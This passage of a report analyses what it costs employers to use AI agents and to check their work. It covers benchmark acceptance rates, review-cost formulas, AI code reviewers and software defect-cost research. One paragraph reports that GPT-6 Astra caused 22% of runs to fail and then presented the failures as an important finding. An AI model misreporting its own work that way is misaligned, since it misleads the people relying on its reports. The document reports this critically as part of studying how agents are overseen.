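The Remote Labor Index is the benchmark that comes closest to a client's verdict. It contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, each with the original brief and a professional's finished work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, although agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the work is unacceptable.

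*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Despite this very rapid progress, a client would still have turned down about five in six of Fable 5's deliverables. Anthropic has since released stronger versions of Fable.

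At acceptance rates this low, computing costs matter even before counting the cost of checking the work. The average project was worth $633, close to the invented professional's fee. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 once on each of 100 such projects and hires a freelancer whenever the result is unacceptable. Fable 5 would complete about 16 of them acceptably, saving the client roughly $10,000 in freelancer fees, so the client comes out ahead only if each attempt costs less than about $100. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, but most projects stayed below that cap, and the average cost may have been well under $100. For Opus 4.8, the break-even cost is about $53, slightly more than its $50 cap. But a few expensive projects pull up the average value. The median project was worth only $200, which lowers Fable 5's break-even cost to $32 per attempt.

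Part of the reason is that these freelancers earned only about $22 an hour, over an average of 29 hours per project, compared with $150 an hour in the invented example. The same computing bill is a much larger fraction of a low wage.

The agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken the professionals longer, so the formulas for how retries grow with task length don't apply to this kind of work. They took minutes to complete some coding and digital art that would have taken people hours, but couldn't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

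The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on older models, where the judge and the humans each accepted about 3% of projects overall. On newer models the judge was far too lenient, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Using the judge's rates for these models would underestimate the cost per accepted project by a factor of two to three. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why judging is difficult. It delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the model in the right software to notice this.

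### Newer models on office work

In later tests, too, agents produced partly good work much more often than acceptable work. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives agents projects that would take people several weeks, with the information scattered over thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria of any agent tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Clients may not require work to meet every criterion, so 3% probably underestimates how often they would accept it.

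The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a colleague who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

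Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them met the employee standard. Epoch had already removed chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that task. The result is therefore less discouraging than it sounds, since removing tasks that models have mastered makes them more likely to fail the test.

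Even agents that scored high on such benchmarks would remain untested on some kinds of work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes projects that require dealing directly with a client.

### How much feedback could recover

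The main objection to all these acceptance rates is that rejected output may still be useful. METR does not claim that agents can't pass a maintainer's review, and thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality and project conventions. This is plausible, because a firm can write down its conventions and include them in every instruction at little cost, and an agent can revise its work after a comment just as a person can.

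The evidence on how much this helps is limited but mostly encouraging. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* reports that an agent completed its task correctly after it was shown how a person had gone through the scanned bills one by one. The same kind of help did nothing for an agent that couldn't find its files, but when a person fetched them, that agent finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

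The Remote Labor Index scores already reflect some feedback. The Center for AI Safety had a second agent criticise each deliverable, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. This improved the results, but Fable 5 still fell short on 84% of projects. A client's comments might improve the work more, since the critic shares many of the first agent's weaknesses.

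A person's comments cost more than the revision. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example comments on each rejected output, the agent revises it for another $18, and half of the revisions are acceptable. Four attempts and one revision cost $90 and yield an average of 1.5 accepted outputs, so the computing cost per accepted output falls from $72 to $60. But the reviewer examines three outputs to accept an average of 1.5, which is still two for each one accepted. A second look may be quicker than the first, but ten minutes spent writing comments costs $25, compared with $18 for the revision.

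## What it costs to check an agent's work

The figure of $36 per success assumes that someone can tell good outputs from bad ones at no cost. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents an OpenAI benchmark, gives an idea of what this costs in office work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and others graded the results. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to assess a finished deliverable. The graders were ranking deliverables against each other, so an employer who only has to accept or reject one might be quicker.

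In the invented example, reviewing an attempt takes 27% of the professional's four hours, or 65 minutes. That review costs $162, nine times as much as the $18 attempt.

### Retrying until a check accepts the work

Let a be the attempt cost, p the success rate and v the cost of checking one output. The check accepts good work with probability s and bad work with probability f. An attempt then produces an accepted good output with probability ps and a false acceptance, a bad output that the check lets through, with probability (1 − p)f. Adding these gives the chance that the check accepts any one attempt, and dividing one by that chance gives the average number of attempts needed. Each attempt costs a + v, because somebody has to check the failures too. So

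cost per accepted output = (a + v) / (ps + (1 − p)f),

defective share of accepted outputs = (1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With a perfect check, s is 1 and f is 0, so the invented agent costs ($18 + $162) / 0.5 = $360 per accepted output, or 60% of the professional's $600. Reviews account for $324 of the $360.

Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. The cost per accepted output falls to $313, but 17% of the accepted outputs are defective. The employer pays less only because the reviewer sometimes accepts a bad output instead of having the agent try again. The cost per good accepted output is $379.

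The employer could also try the agent once and give the task to the professional if the review finds a fault. With a perfect check, this costs $18 + $162 + half of $600, or $480.

When checking was free, the agent's success rate could fall to 3% before the agent cost as much as the professional. With a $162 review, it can fall only to 30%, since each attempt now costs $180 and $180 / 0.3 = $600. This matters most for long tasks. If a review takes 27% of the human time at every task length, the invented agent breaks even with the professional at about seven hours if its failure rate is constant, down from 20 hours with free checking. If its failure rate declines, it breaks even at about nine hours, down from about 40. The choice of failure-rate curve now matters much less, because the agent costs more than the professional before the two curves diverge.

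Splitting a long task still helps when someone can check the pieces separately. A 16-hour task divided into four pieces would cost 4 × $360 = $1,440, compared with $2,400 for the professional. If the agent attempted the whole task at once with a constant failure rate, it would need 16 attempts at $72 each and 16 reviews at $648 each, which would cost $11,520.

The forum model of agent costs from the section on failed attempts can include a review that takes 20% as long as the task. The review adds $30 per hour of human work to the $17.60 for computing, so checking makes up 63% of the total. Under a range of plausible assumptions, the model puts that share between 45% and 70%. In the invented example it is 90%, because the attempts are cheaper and the reviews longer. Cheaper computing would save little in that example, since each accepted output would still cost $324 even if attempts were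 free.

### Why more attempts don't fix a faulty check

If an employer limits the number of attempts, allowing more of them raises the chance of getting some accepted output, but it doesn't make an accepted output more likely to be good. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this. With at most N attempts, and A for the chance that the check accepts any one of them, the probability of ending up with a good output is

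(ps / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches one, and the probability approaches ps / A, the share of accepted outputs that are good. In the invented example, the employer gets good work 47.5% of the time with one attempt and 76% with three, but more attempts can't raise this above 83%.

The formula applies only when the agent has the same success rate on every task. Suppose again that the agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the rest, with the same reviewer as before. About 1% of accepted outputs on the easy tasks are defective, but the share rises to about 80% on the hard tasks, where the reviewer sees many bad outputs for each good one and accepts some of them. If the employer retries every task until the reviewer accepts an output, about 41% of the finished work is defective, compared with 17% when every task has a success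 rate of 50%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same thing in programming problems with human-written tests. Weak models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the harder ones, a solution that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. When the analysis also penalized wrong solutions that passed, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

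A perfect reviewer would catch every defect, but the employer would still have to pay for the reviews. Reviewing every attempt raises the cost of a task with a 5% success rate from $360 to $3,600, so an employer would do better to stop after a few failures and give such tasks to the professional.

### GDPval's speed-ups with and without review

When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, it said leading models could do the tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the claim and its main caveat, that the figures covered only the models' running time and the price of using them.

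The GDPval paper also estimates the savings when an expert reviews the work. Let H be the expert's time for the task, M the model's time, V the review time and w the win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's deliverable to the human one. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever its deliverable is unsatisfactory, the expected time is

M + V + (1 − w)H.

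If the expert keeps trying until a deliverable is satisfactory, it is

(M + V) / w,

which is the formula for a perfect check with times in place of costs. For GPT-5, a single try takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Patwardhan and colleagues report these speed-ups:

| Model | Win rate | Model time only | One try, then redo | Retry until satisfactory |
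|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced a deliverable 327 times as fast as an expert, but an expert who kept retrying the model would have taken more than twice as long as one who never used it. With review times this long, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons before it saves any time. The savings in money were slightly larger than the savings in time. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert on its own, and 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper once review was included.

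A deliverable can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough, so treating every loss to the expert as a failure is too strict. When other experts re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic (about 3% as catastrophic) and preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the human work. If only the bad and catastrophic deliverables had to be redone, that would be at most 18% of GPT-5's output, and the speed-up from a single try would be about 2.2.

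Even if no deliverable needed repair, the expert would still have to review it, which limits the speed-up. In *Counting the Bandages*, a reanalysis of GDPval, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) calculates this limit as 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6. So the speed-up with GPT-5 is between 1.1 and 3.6, depending on how much work it takes to fix a deliverable that isn't good enough.

Newer models have moved closer to the limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. These figures include ties, which the paper's win rate excludes, but an employer would usually be satisfied with a tie. With 84.9% as the win rate, and assuming that GPT-5.5 takes as long as GPT-5, the formulas give a speed-up of 2.3 with one try and 3.0 with retries. Even a perfect model would reach only 3.6, so any gain beyond that has to come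 from reviewing work faster or skipping some reviews.

The models' running time has also grown. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work*, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2 as more than eleven times faster than professionals on GDPval, rather than a hundred times. If that applies to the same 220 tasks, a deliverable could take up to 37 minutes, and the limit would be about 2.8 for someone who waited idly for it. Most people would do something else in the meantime, so the longer run would delay the work more than raise the labour cost.

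Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their method is unfair to the models in some ways, because an expert who sees a bad deliverable can improve the instructions before the next try, and reviews get quicker with practice. The calculation also leaves out the review that a professional's own work would often receive. If the invented professional's output needed the same $162 review, it would cost $762, and the agent's $360 would be 47% of the human cost instead of 60%. On the other hand, the calculation assumes reviews catch every fault and leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

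### How much checking is worth paying for

So far we have assumed a review of fixed length. In practice a reviewer can stop early, and Lijo's paper models when to do so. Suppose a draft contains a defect with probability q. If there is one, finding it takes k minutes on average, and the chance of finding it is the same in each minute until it is found. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft contains an undetected defect is q × e^(−V/k).

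A defect costs r minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it escapes and someone has to deal with it later. One more minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of about q × e^(−V/k) / k, and each find saves c − r minutes. The reviewer should continue as long as this expected saving is more than the minute spent. That means stopping when the chance of a remaining defect has fallen to

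q* = k / (c − r),

which takes V = k × ln(q / q*) minutes.

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped defect wastes 10 hours. The threshold q* is then 5/590, or 0.85%. The reviewer should spend 20 minutes on each draft if half of the agent's drafts are defective, and 9 minutes if 5% are. If fewer than 0.85% are defective, checking isn't worth the time. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, until the rate gets close to the threshold.

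The model also predicts that a more reliable agent won't make the finished work more reliable until its error rate drops below the threshold. Until then, someone reviewing a better agent's work checks less and stops at the same 0.85% chance of a remaining defect, so the employer gets the work sooner but with as many defects as before. Making defects easier to find does reduce them, because a smaller k lowers the threshold. For example, if an agent cites the page behind every figure in a report, the reviewer can find errors faster and has reason to look for rarer ones.

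Reviewers who trust an agent too much check too little. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the agent is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per draft if the true error rate is above 8.5%. But the extra defects add more time than that, so the total time rises by 33.5 minutes, most of it after the draft is handed over. A record of how long tasks take would show only the saving.

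An employer also has to check many drafts to establish that an agent's work no longer needs checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the employer would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind of work in a row without finding a defect.

These results rely on the simplifying assumptions that a draft has at most one defect that matters, repairs always work, and the reviewer never mistakes good work for bad. The reviewer must also know the agent's error rate and the cost of an escaped defect. When Lijo tried other assumptions about how the chance of finding a defect changes during the search, the logarithmic rule no longer held, but too much trust still led to less checking and never reduced the number of escaped defects.

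The same search rule can show what better checking would cost in the invented example. If 65 minutes of review lets through 20% of bad outputs, then half as long lets through 45% and twice as long lets through 4%. Assume that the reviewer accepts 95% of good outputs in each case:

| Review per attempt | Bad outputs accepted | Cost per accepted output | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes, $81 | 45% | $142 | 32% |
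| 65 minutes, $162 | 20% | $313 | 17% |
| 130 minutes, $324 | 4% | $691 | 4% |

The agent is cheap if the employer tolerates a defect in one of every three outputs, but it costs more than the professional if the employer tolerates only one in 25. The professional's work would also contain some defects, so a fair comparison depends on how many there would be and what a defect costs.

### Work that is cheap to check

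Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are the easiest work to check, because a program can verify every step. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers and that the proof was later verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that usually takes far less time than following the proof.

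*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) places software between proofs and ordinary text in how easily it can be checked, because tests run automatically but are less thorough than a proof checker. In the formula, v is close to zero but f may be large. In the previous section's version of the invented example, the employer would have accepted only half of the outputs that passed, and the tests let through one in three bad attempts.

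In office work, how long checking takes depends on what could be wrong. Comparing a revenue figure with a company's accounts takes a few minutes. Deciding whether a report compares the right companies, or whether its method can answer the client's question, may require an expert to work through much of the problem again. GDPval's average of 109 minutes covers both kinds of checking, as well as matters of taste such as slide layout.

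Firms can save time by checking only the work where a mistake would matter. OpenAI's communications team, for example, built a system that scores requests for its staff to speak at events by risk. An agent can handle the low-risk requests, and people review the rest. This reduces the average cost of checking, but it relies on accurate scoring, since nobody will look at a risky request that the system has scored as safe.

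### What AI reviewers can take over

The obvious way to make checking cheaper is to have another AI do it. The best evidence on how well this works comes from code review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later found and fixed. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before the change was merged into the project, and the rest were found only afterwards. AI reviewers examined each change without being told that it contained a bug.

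The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. A review cost an average of $2.97 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found the bug in 47.7% of cases. If AI reviewers keep improving at that rate, any figure for what they miss will soon be out of date.

Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the AI would have found 82.1% of all the bugs, compared with about 86% if their misses had been unrelated. So the AI tended slightly to miss the same bugs as people, but it would still have been valuable as a second reviewer.

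The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of files, and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. They also rarely ran the code. On 800 changes from two large private code repositories, their performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the rest of the project to find. The AI reviewers were better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, but worse at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

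*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures from a similar test. The best systems found about a third of the known defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. The systems ran on older or smaller models, of which GPT-5.2 was the strongest, and many of them made only one pass over the changed lines. Judges still considered 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful. A team could therefore like a reviewer's comments without noticing that the reviewer misses nearly all of the serious bugs.

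*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection of code. An agent can consider the full files, tests, history and documentation, and it can repair a fault as soon as it finds one. It also doesn't get tired or have to fit reviews around meetings. These advantages are real, and the rapid improvement that Yang and colleagues measured supports the argument. But an agent with access to the whole project may still not look in the right place, and Yang and colleagues' results on private code suggest that it often doesn't.

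For an employer, the value of an AI reviewer depends on how far its mistakes overlap with those of the human reviewer. Suppose that in the invented example an AI review costs $3 and rejects 70% of bad outputs, roughly in line with the best result on open-source code. Suppose it also rejects 10% of good outputs, which is purely an assumption. The human reviewer is the one from before, who accepts 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones:

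| Who checks each attempt | Cost per accepted output | Defective share |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | $35 | 25% |
| Person only | $313 | 17% |
| AI first, then a person, with unrelated misses | $258 | 7% |
| AI first, then a person, where the AI misses everything the person misses | $224 | 19% |

Adding the AI reviewer saves money in both combined cases because it rejects many bad outputs before a person spends 65 minutes on them. It improves quality only if it catches defects the person would have missed. Using the AI reviewer alone brings the cost back down to about the original $36, but a quarter of the accepted work is defective.

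The table probably overstates how decisive the AI reviewer is. Yang and colleagues measured whether it mentioned the bug, not whether it would have rejected the change. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and someone has to decide which ones matter. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but didn't save them time or help them find more of the serious ones.

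False alarms take up human time outside software too. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using AI agents for research in economic theory, with one AI trying to refute the claims that another proposes. A person has to sort through its objections, some of which are only differences in convention. If both AIs rely on the same mistaken step in a proof, neither will detect it.

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking a majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct whenever it increases the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of correct ones. This happened on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

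An AI reviewer can also be misled about how much checking is needed. Lijo tested this with short briefs containing nine financial figures for three companies, inserting one wrong figure into some of the drafts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the drafts and could look up any figure in the companies' filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

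When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. It almost never checked only some of the figures, although the model of checking predicts that the number checked rises gradually with the error rate. The average number of lookups did rise with the logarithm of the error rate, but mainly because the reviewer checked everything in a larger share of its reviews.

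In another test, 30% of the drafts were defective, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Using the stated times, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft but caused a later loss of 135 minutes. Telling it to treat the claimed error rate as unverified barely helped. It often wrote that the rate was unverified but still checked nothing.

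The reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, so all of its errors came from not looking up such a line. This suggests that a firm should require specific checks rather than let the reviewer decide how many to make, at least where the list of things to check is short. But the experiment used one reviewer model and a task in which nine lookups were enough to check everything, and it provides no direct evidence about people.

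Review was a waste in one part of the experiment. Claude Haiku 5.5 made no mistakes in the 140 briefs it wrote without inserted errors. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the finished briefs had no errors either way. At these prices, about 67 correct briefs in a row would have justified skipping the review, but someone would have had to check those briefs to know they were correct.

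## Rework and undetected errors: lessons from accounting for software defects

In the invented example, a person reviews each of the agent's attempts, which brings the cost of an accepted output to $313. About 17% of the accepted outputs are still defective, and the $313 does not include the losses they cause. Manufacturers faced such losses long before software firms did. In the 1940s and 1950s, Joseph Juran and Armand Feigenbaum developed a method for adding up what defects cost a firm. Quality managers used it to show their superiors how much an extra inspection might save.

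### Four kinds of quality cost

The method sorts costs by what they pay for. Prevention costs, such as training, pay for avoiding defects. Appraisal costs pay for looking for defects through tests and inspections. Internal failure costs come from defects that the firm finds before delivery, and external failure costs come from defects found afterwards. *A systematic literature review of software quality cost research* (Karg, Grottke and Beckhaus, 2011) describes this as the scheme that software developers apply most often, although it groups the two kinds of failure cost together.

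The line between appraisal and internal failure isn't always obvious. Black (2000) counts the first run of a software test as appraisal. If the test fails, he counts the expense that follows, including the programmer's debugging time, as internal failure.

By that rule, $18 of the $313 isn't a quality cost, because it pays for the one attempt that would be necessary even if the agent never failed. The first review costs $162. The agent needs an average of 1.74 attempts per accepted output, and the additional 0.74 attempts cost $13 in computing and $120 in reviews.

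| Kind of cost | When an employer delegates to an agent | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Writing clear instructions, supplying context | Not yet counted |
| Appraisal | Reviewing the first attempt | $162 |
| Internal failure | Further attempts and their reviews, repairs | $133 |
| External failure | Correcting escaped defects, paying for the damage | Not yet counted |

The original cost per success, $36, covers one successful attempt and one failed one, so it includes $18 of internal failure costs and nothing from the other three categories. Even within internal failure costs, it leaves out the time people spend reviewing a second attempt, explaining what was wrong with the first, or repairing it themselves.

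After rejecting an output, the employer can expect to spend another $313 on retries before accepting one. Repairing the rejected output is cheaper if the professional can do it in less than about two hours and the result needs no further review.

Spending in one category can reduce costs in another. Slaughter, Harter and Krishnan (1998), in *Evaluating the cost of software quality*, therefore recommend treating quality as an investment. They note that managers in a hurry may skip design reviews and code inspections because they believe these only add time. But a firm can also spend too much on quality, so Slaughter and colleagues want each measure to have its own financial justification.

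### What software firms spend on defects

Published estimates of the cost of software defects are all high, but they vary widely. Karg and colleagues cite a figure of 30% to 50% of development budgets for finding and correcting defects. Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, estimates that this work takes almost half of all spending over the 25-year life of a large system. NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study for the US government's standards agency, puts it at about 80% of development costs.

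Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, estimate that projects spend 40% to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, which means fixing problems that developers could have prevented or fixed earlier with less effort. Karg and colleagues give about the same figure for all work on defects, avoidable or not, so the two figures are unlikely to hold for the same projects. Boehm and Basili cite no study for their estimate.

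Good data on software quality costs are scarce. Karg and colleagues reviewed 87 articles on the subject from 1980 to 2009 and found that fewer than 36% tested their conclusions on real cases. Eleven articles covered prevention, appraisal and failure costs together, and only the one by Slaughter and colleagues had any empirical data. The same three researchers also used records that few outsiders can get to study one division of an IT firm, which had developed 3.5 million lines of code over 12 years (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan).

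These percentages can't simply be added to the cost of an agent or a person. The hypothetical professional's four hours already include any debugging done before handing over the work, so adding 40% for rework would count it twice. An agent's rework is easier to overlook because the computing bill includes its further attempts but not the time other people spend on the rework.

Some rework is also useful. Boehm and Basili point out that users often discover what they need by trying a prototype, and warn against counting the resulting changes as avoidable defects. A client who rejects an agent's first draft may have learned something from it, and at $18 a draft that could be cheap.

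The NIST study is the best-known attempt to measure what software defects cost everyone, including users. The Research Triangle Institute, which carried it out, estimated that inadequate testing cost the transportation equipment and financial services industries $5.85 billion a year. It then extrapolated from the cost per employee to get $59.5 billion for the whole US economy, of which better testing could feasibly save $22.2 billion. The samples were small for such a large estimate. For financial services, the researchers interviewed four software developers and 98 users, according to IT World Canada's *Study: Buggy software costs nearly $60B annually*.

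ThinkAdvisor's *Software Bugs Cost Billions Annually* (2002) reports that users bore more than half of the national cost of software defects. A developer that counted only its own expenses would have missed most of the total. An employer that counts only what it spends on an agent can make the same mistake if its clients are the ones who discover the agent's errors.

The $59.5 billion is also easy to misread because it measures the cost of delay, that is, what the economy would save if developers found and removed every bug as soon as it appeared. How much delay costs is one of the most disputed questions in software engineering.

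### Do late fixes cost 100 times more?

Boehm and Basili's list begins with the claim that finding and fixing a software problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as doing so during planning and design. The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier mistakes. One wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals that have to change. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) reports a range of 50 to 200 times, from a 1988 article by Boehm and Philip Papaccio.

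If this were true of agents' work, even a few false acceptances could eliminate the savings. Suppose that in the invented example, a defect the reviewer finds takes an hour to repair, at a cost of $150. The 17.4% of accepted outputs that contain an undetected defect would add $2,610 to the average cost of an accepted output if each such defect cost 100 times as much, or $78 if it cost three times as much.

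Boehm and Basili added the word "often" to their claim in 2001 because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to five to one. Good design can reduce the ratio in large systems by confining most fixes to small, separate parts of the program.

#### Where the number comes from

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the claim through the literature. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or his related work. The book's chart combines data from large projects of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Menzies and colleagues found only five further sources with evidence from real projects, and in most cases nobody can now inspect the underlying data. It is unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money in two of the original four sources.

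Later citations made the evidence look stronger than it was. One paper listed nine "studies" of how costs rise, with increases of up to a thousandfold. Menzies and colleagues checked them and found that only Boehm's book was based on real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples, and another was a pen-and-paper exercise.

*Diseased disciplines*, by the programmer Laurent Bossavit, examines a chart from a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady, which is often cited as evidence that a defect in the requirements costs more the later someone finds it. The chart compares only defects found after release, and shows that those introduced earliest cost the most to fix. This could be true even if finding them sooner would have saved nothing, because mistakes in requirements may be harder to fix than mistakes in code. Bossavit also found a 1989 article by Grady, probably about the same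 study, which says that repair times were not accurately recorded and that averages from other studies were used instead.

According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Bossavit also concluded that Boehm's book misrepresented the few studies it cited, one of which had found a two-to-one ratio in the opposite direction. *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (Morgan, 2018), a message to a system safety mailing list, objects that weak evidence doesn't make a claim false, especially when controlled trials are so difficult and expensive. That is a fair objection to anyone who says late fixes never cost more, but it doesn't justify an employer multiplying a repair bill by 100.

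Some of the apparent increase may come from how the cost is calculated. Jones argues that the cost per defect rises late in a project partly because the fixed cost of testing is spread over fewer defects. Suppose a round of tests costs $5,000 to prepare and run, and each repair costs $100. If the tests find 50 defects, the average cost is $200 per defect. If better work earlier in the project leaves only five defects to find, the average rises to $1,100, even though each repair still costs $100 and the total has fallen from $10,000 to $5,500.

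#### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, using a database of 47,376 logged defects. For each defect, developers had recorded the stage at which it entered the project and the stage at which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it dealt with, so the results include finding a defect as well as fixing it. These are some of the median times, in minutes:

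| Defect introduced during | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The largest increase was threefold, for planning defects that survived until developers tested individual units of code. It was also the only increase that passed the researchers' statistical tests. Requirements defects took about 2.5 times as long at the integration stage, when developers combine the units, but individual times varied so much that the difference could be chance. The most time-consuming defects didn't show a hundredfold increase either. For requirements defects, the 90th percentile time rose from 42 minutes at the first review to 126 minutes in system testing.

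These projects may have been unusually favourable. A typical project had six people and lasted about two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method built around early reviews and developed by the employer of two of the researchers. Developers removed 44% of the defects before writing any code.

The data also stop at delivery, whereas the 100-to-1 ratio is about costs after delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older sources also reported steep increases during development, some more than thirtyfold, which should have shown up in the new data. This is a strong argument against a universal law of rising costs, but the data don't measure what a defect costs once customers depend on the software.

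#### Which defects get more expensive

*The Economics of Software Quality*, which Jones co-wrote, maintains that the cost of fixing a defect doesn't depend on when it is found. ACCU's review of the book accepts this for coding errors but not for design errors, which take much longer to fix in the reviewer's experience. The table above fits that distinction only loosely. The times for coding defects hardly change, and the larger increases are for defects from planning and requirements.

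This distinction probably applies to agents' work too. If an agent misspells a client's name in a report, correcting it takes as long next month as it does today. But if the agent misunderstands what the client sells and then does 40 hours' worth of work on a market analysis, someone may have to redo most of the analysis. Checking the first few steps of a long task is therefore more valuable than checking the same amount of work near the end.

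Repair time is also only part of what an escaped defect costs. A wrong figure that takes ten minutes to correct may already have lost a client a contract. Boehm and Basili give the example of a commercial billing system, where defects lead to lost sales, extra customer service and sometimes lawsuits. They estimate that these losses roughly equal the entire cost of developing and maintaining the software.

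### The break-even defect cost

An employer often can't say in advance what an average escaped defect will cost. Lijo proposes working out instead how expensive defects would have to be for the agent to stop saving time. This break-even defect cost is

minutes saved per task / extra escaped defects per task.

Suppose using an agent saves 18 minutes per task by the time the work is handed over, but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks than doing the work by hand. The break-even time per defect is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours. The agent saves time overall only if the average escaped defect takes less than that to deal with. Health economists use a ratio of the same form to decide whether a better treatment is worth its higher price.

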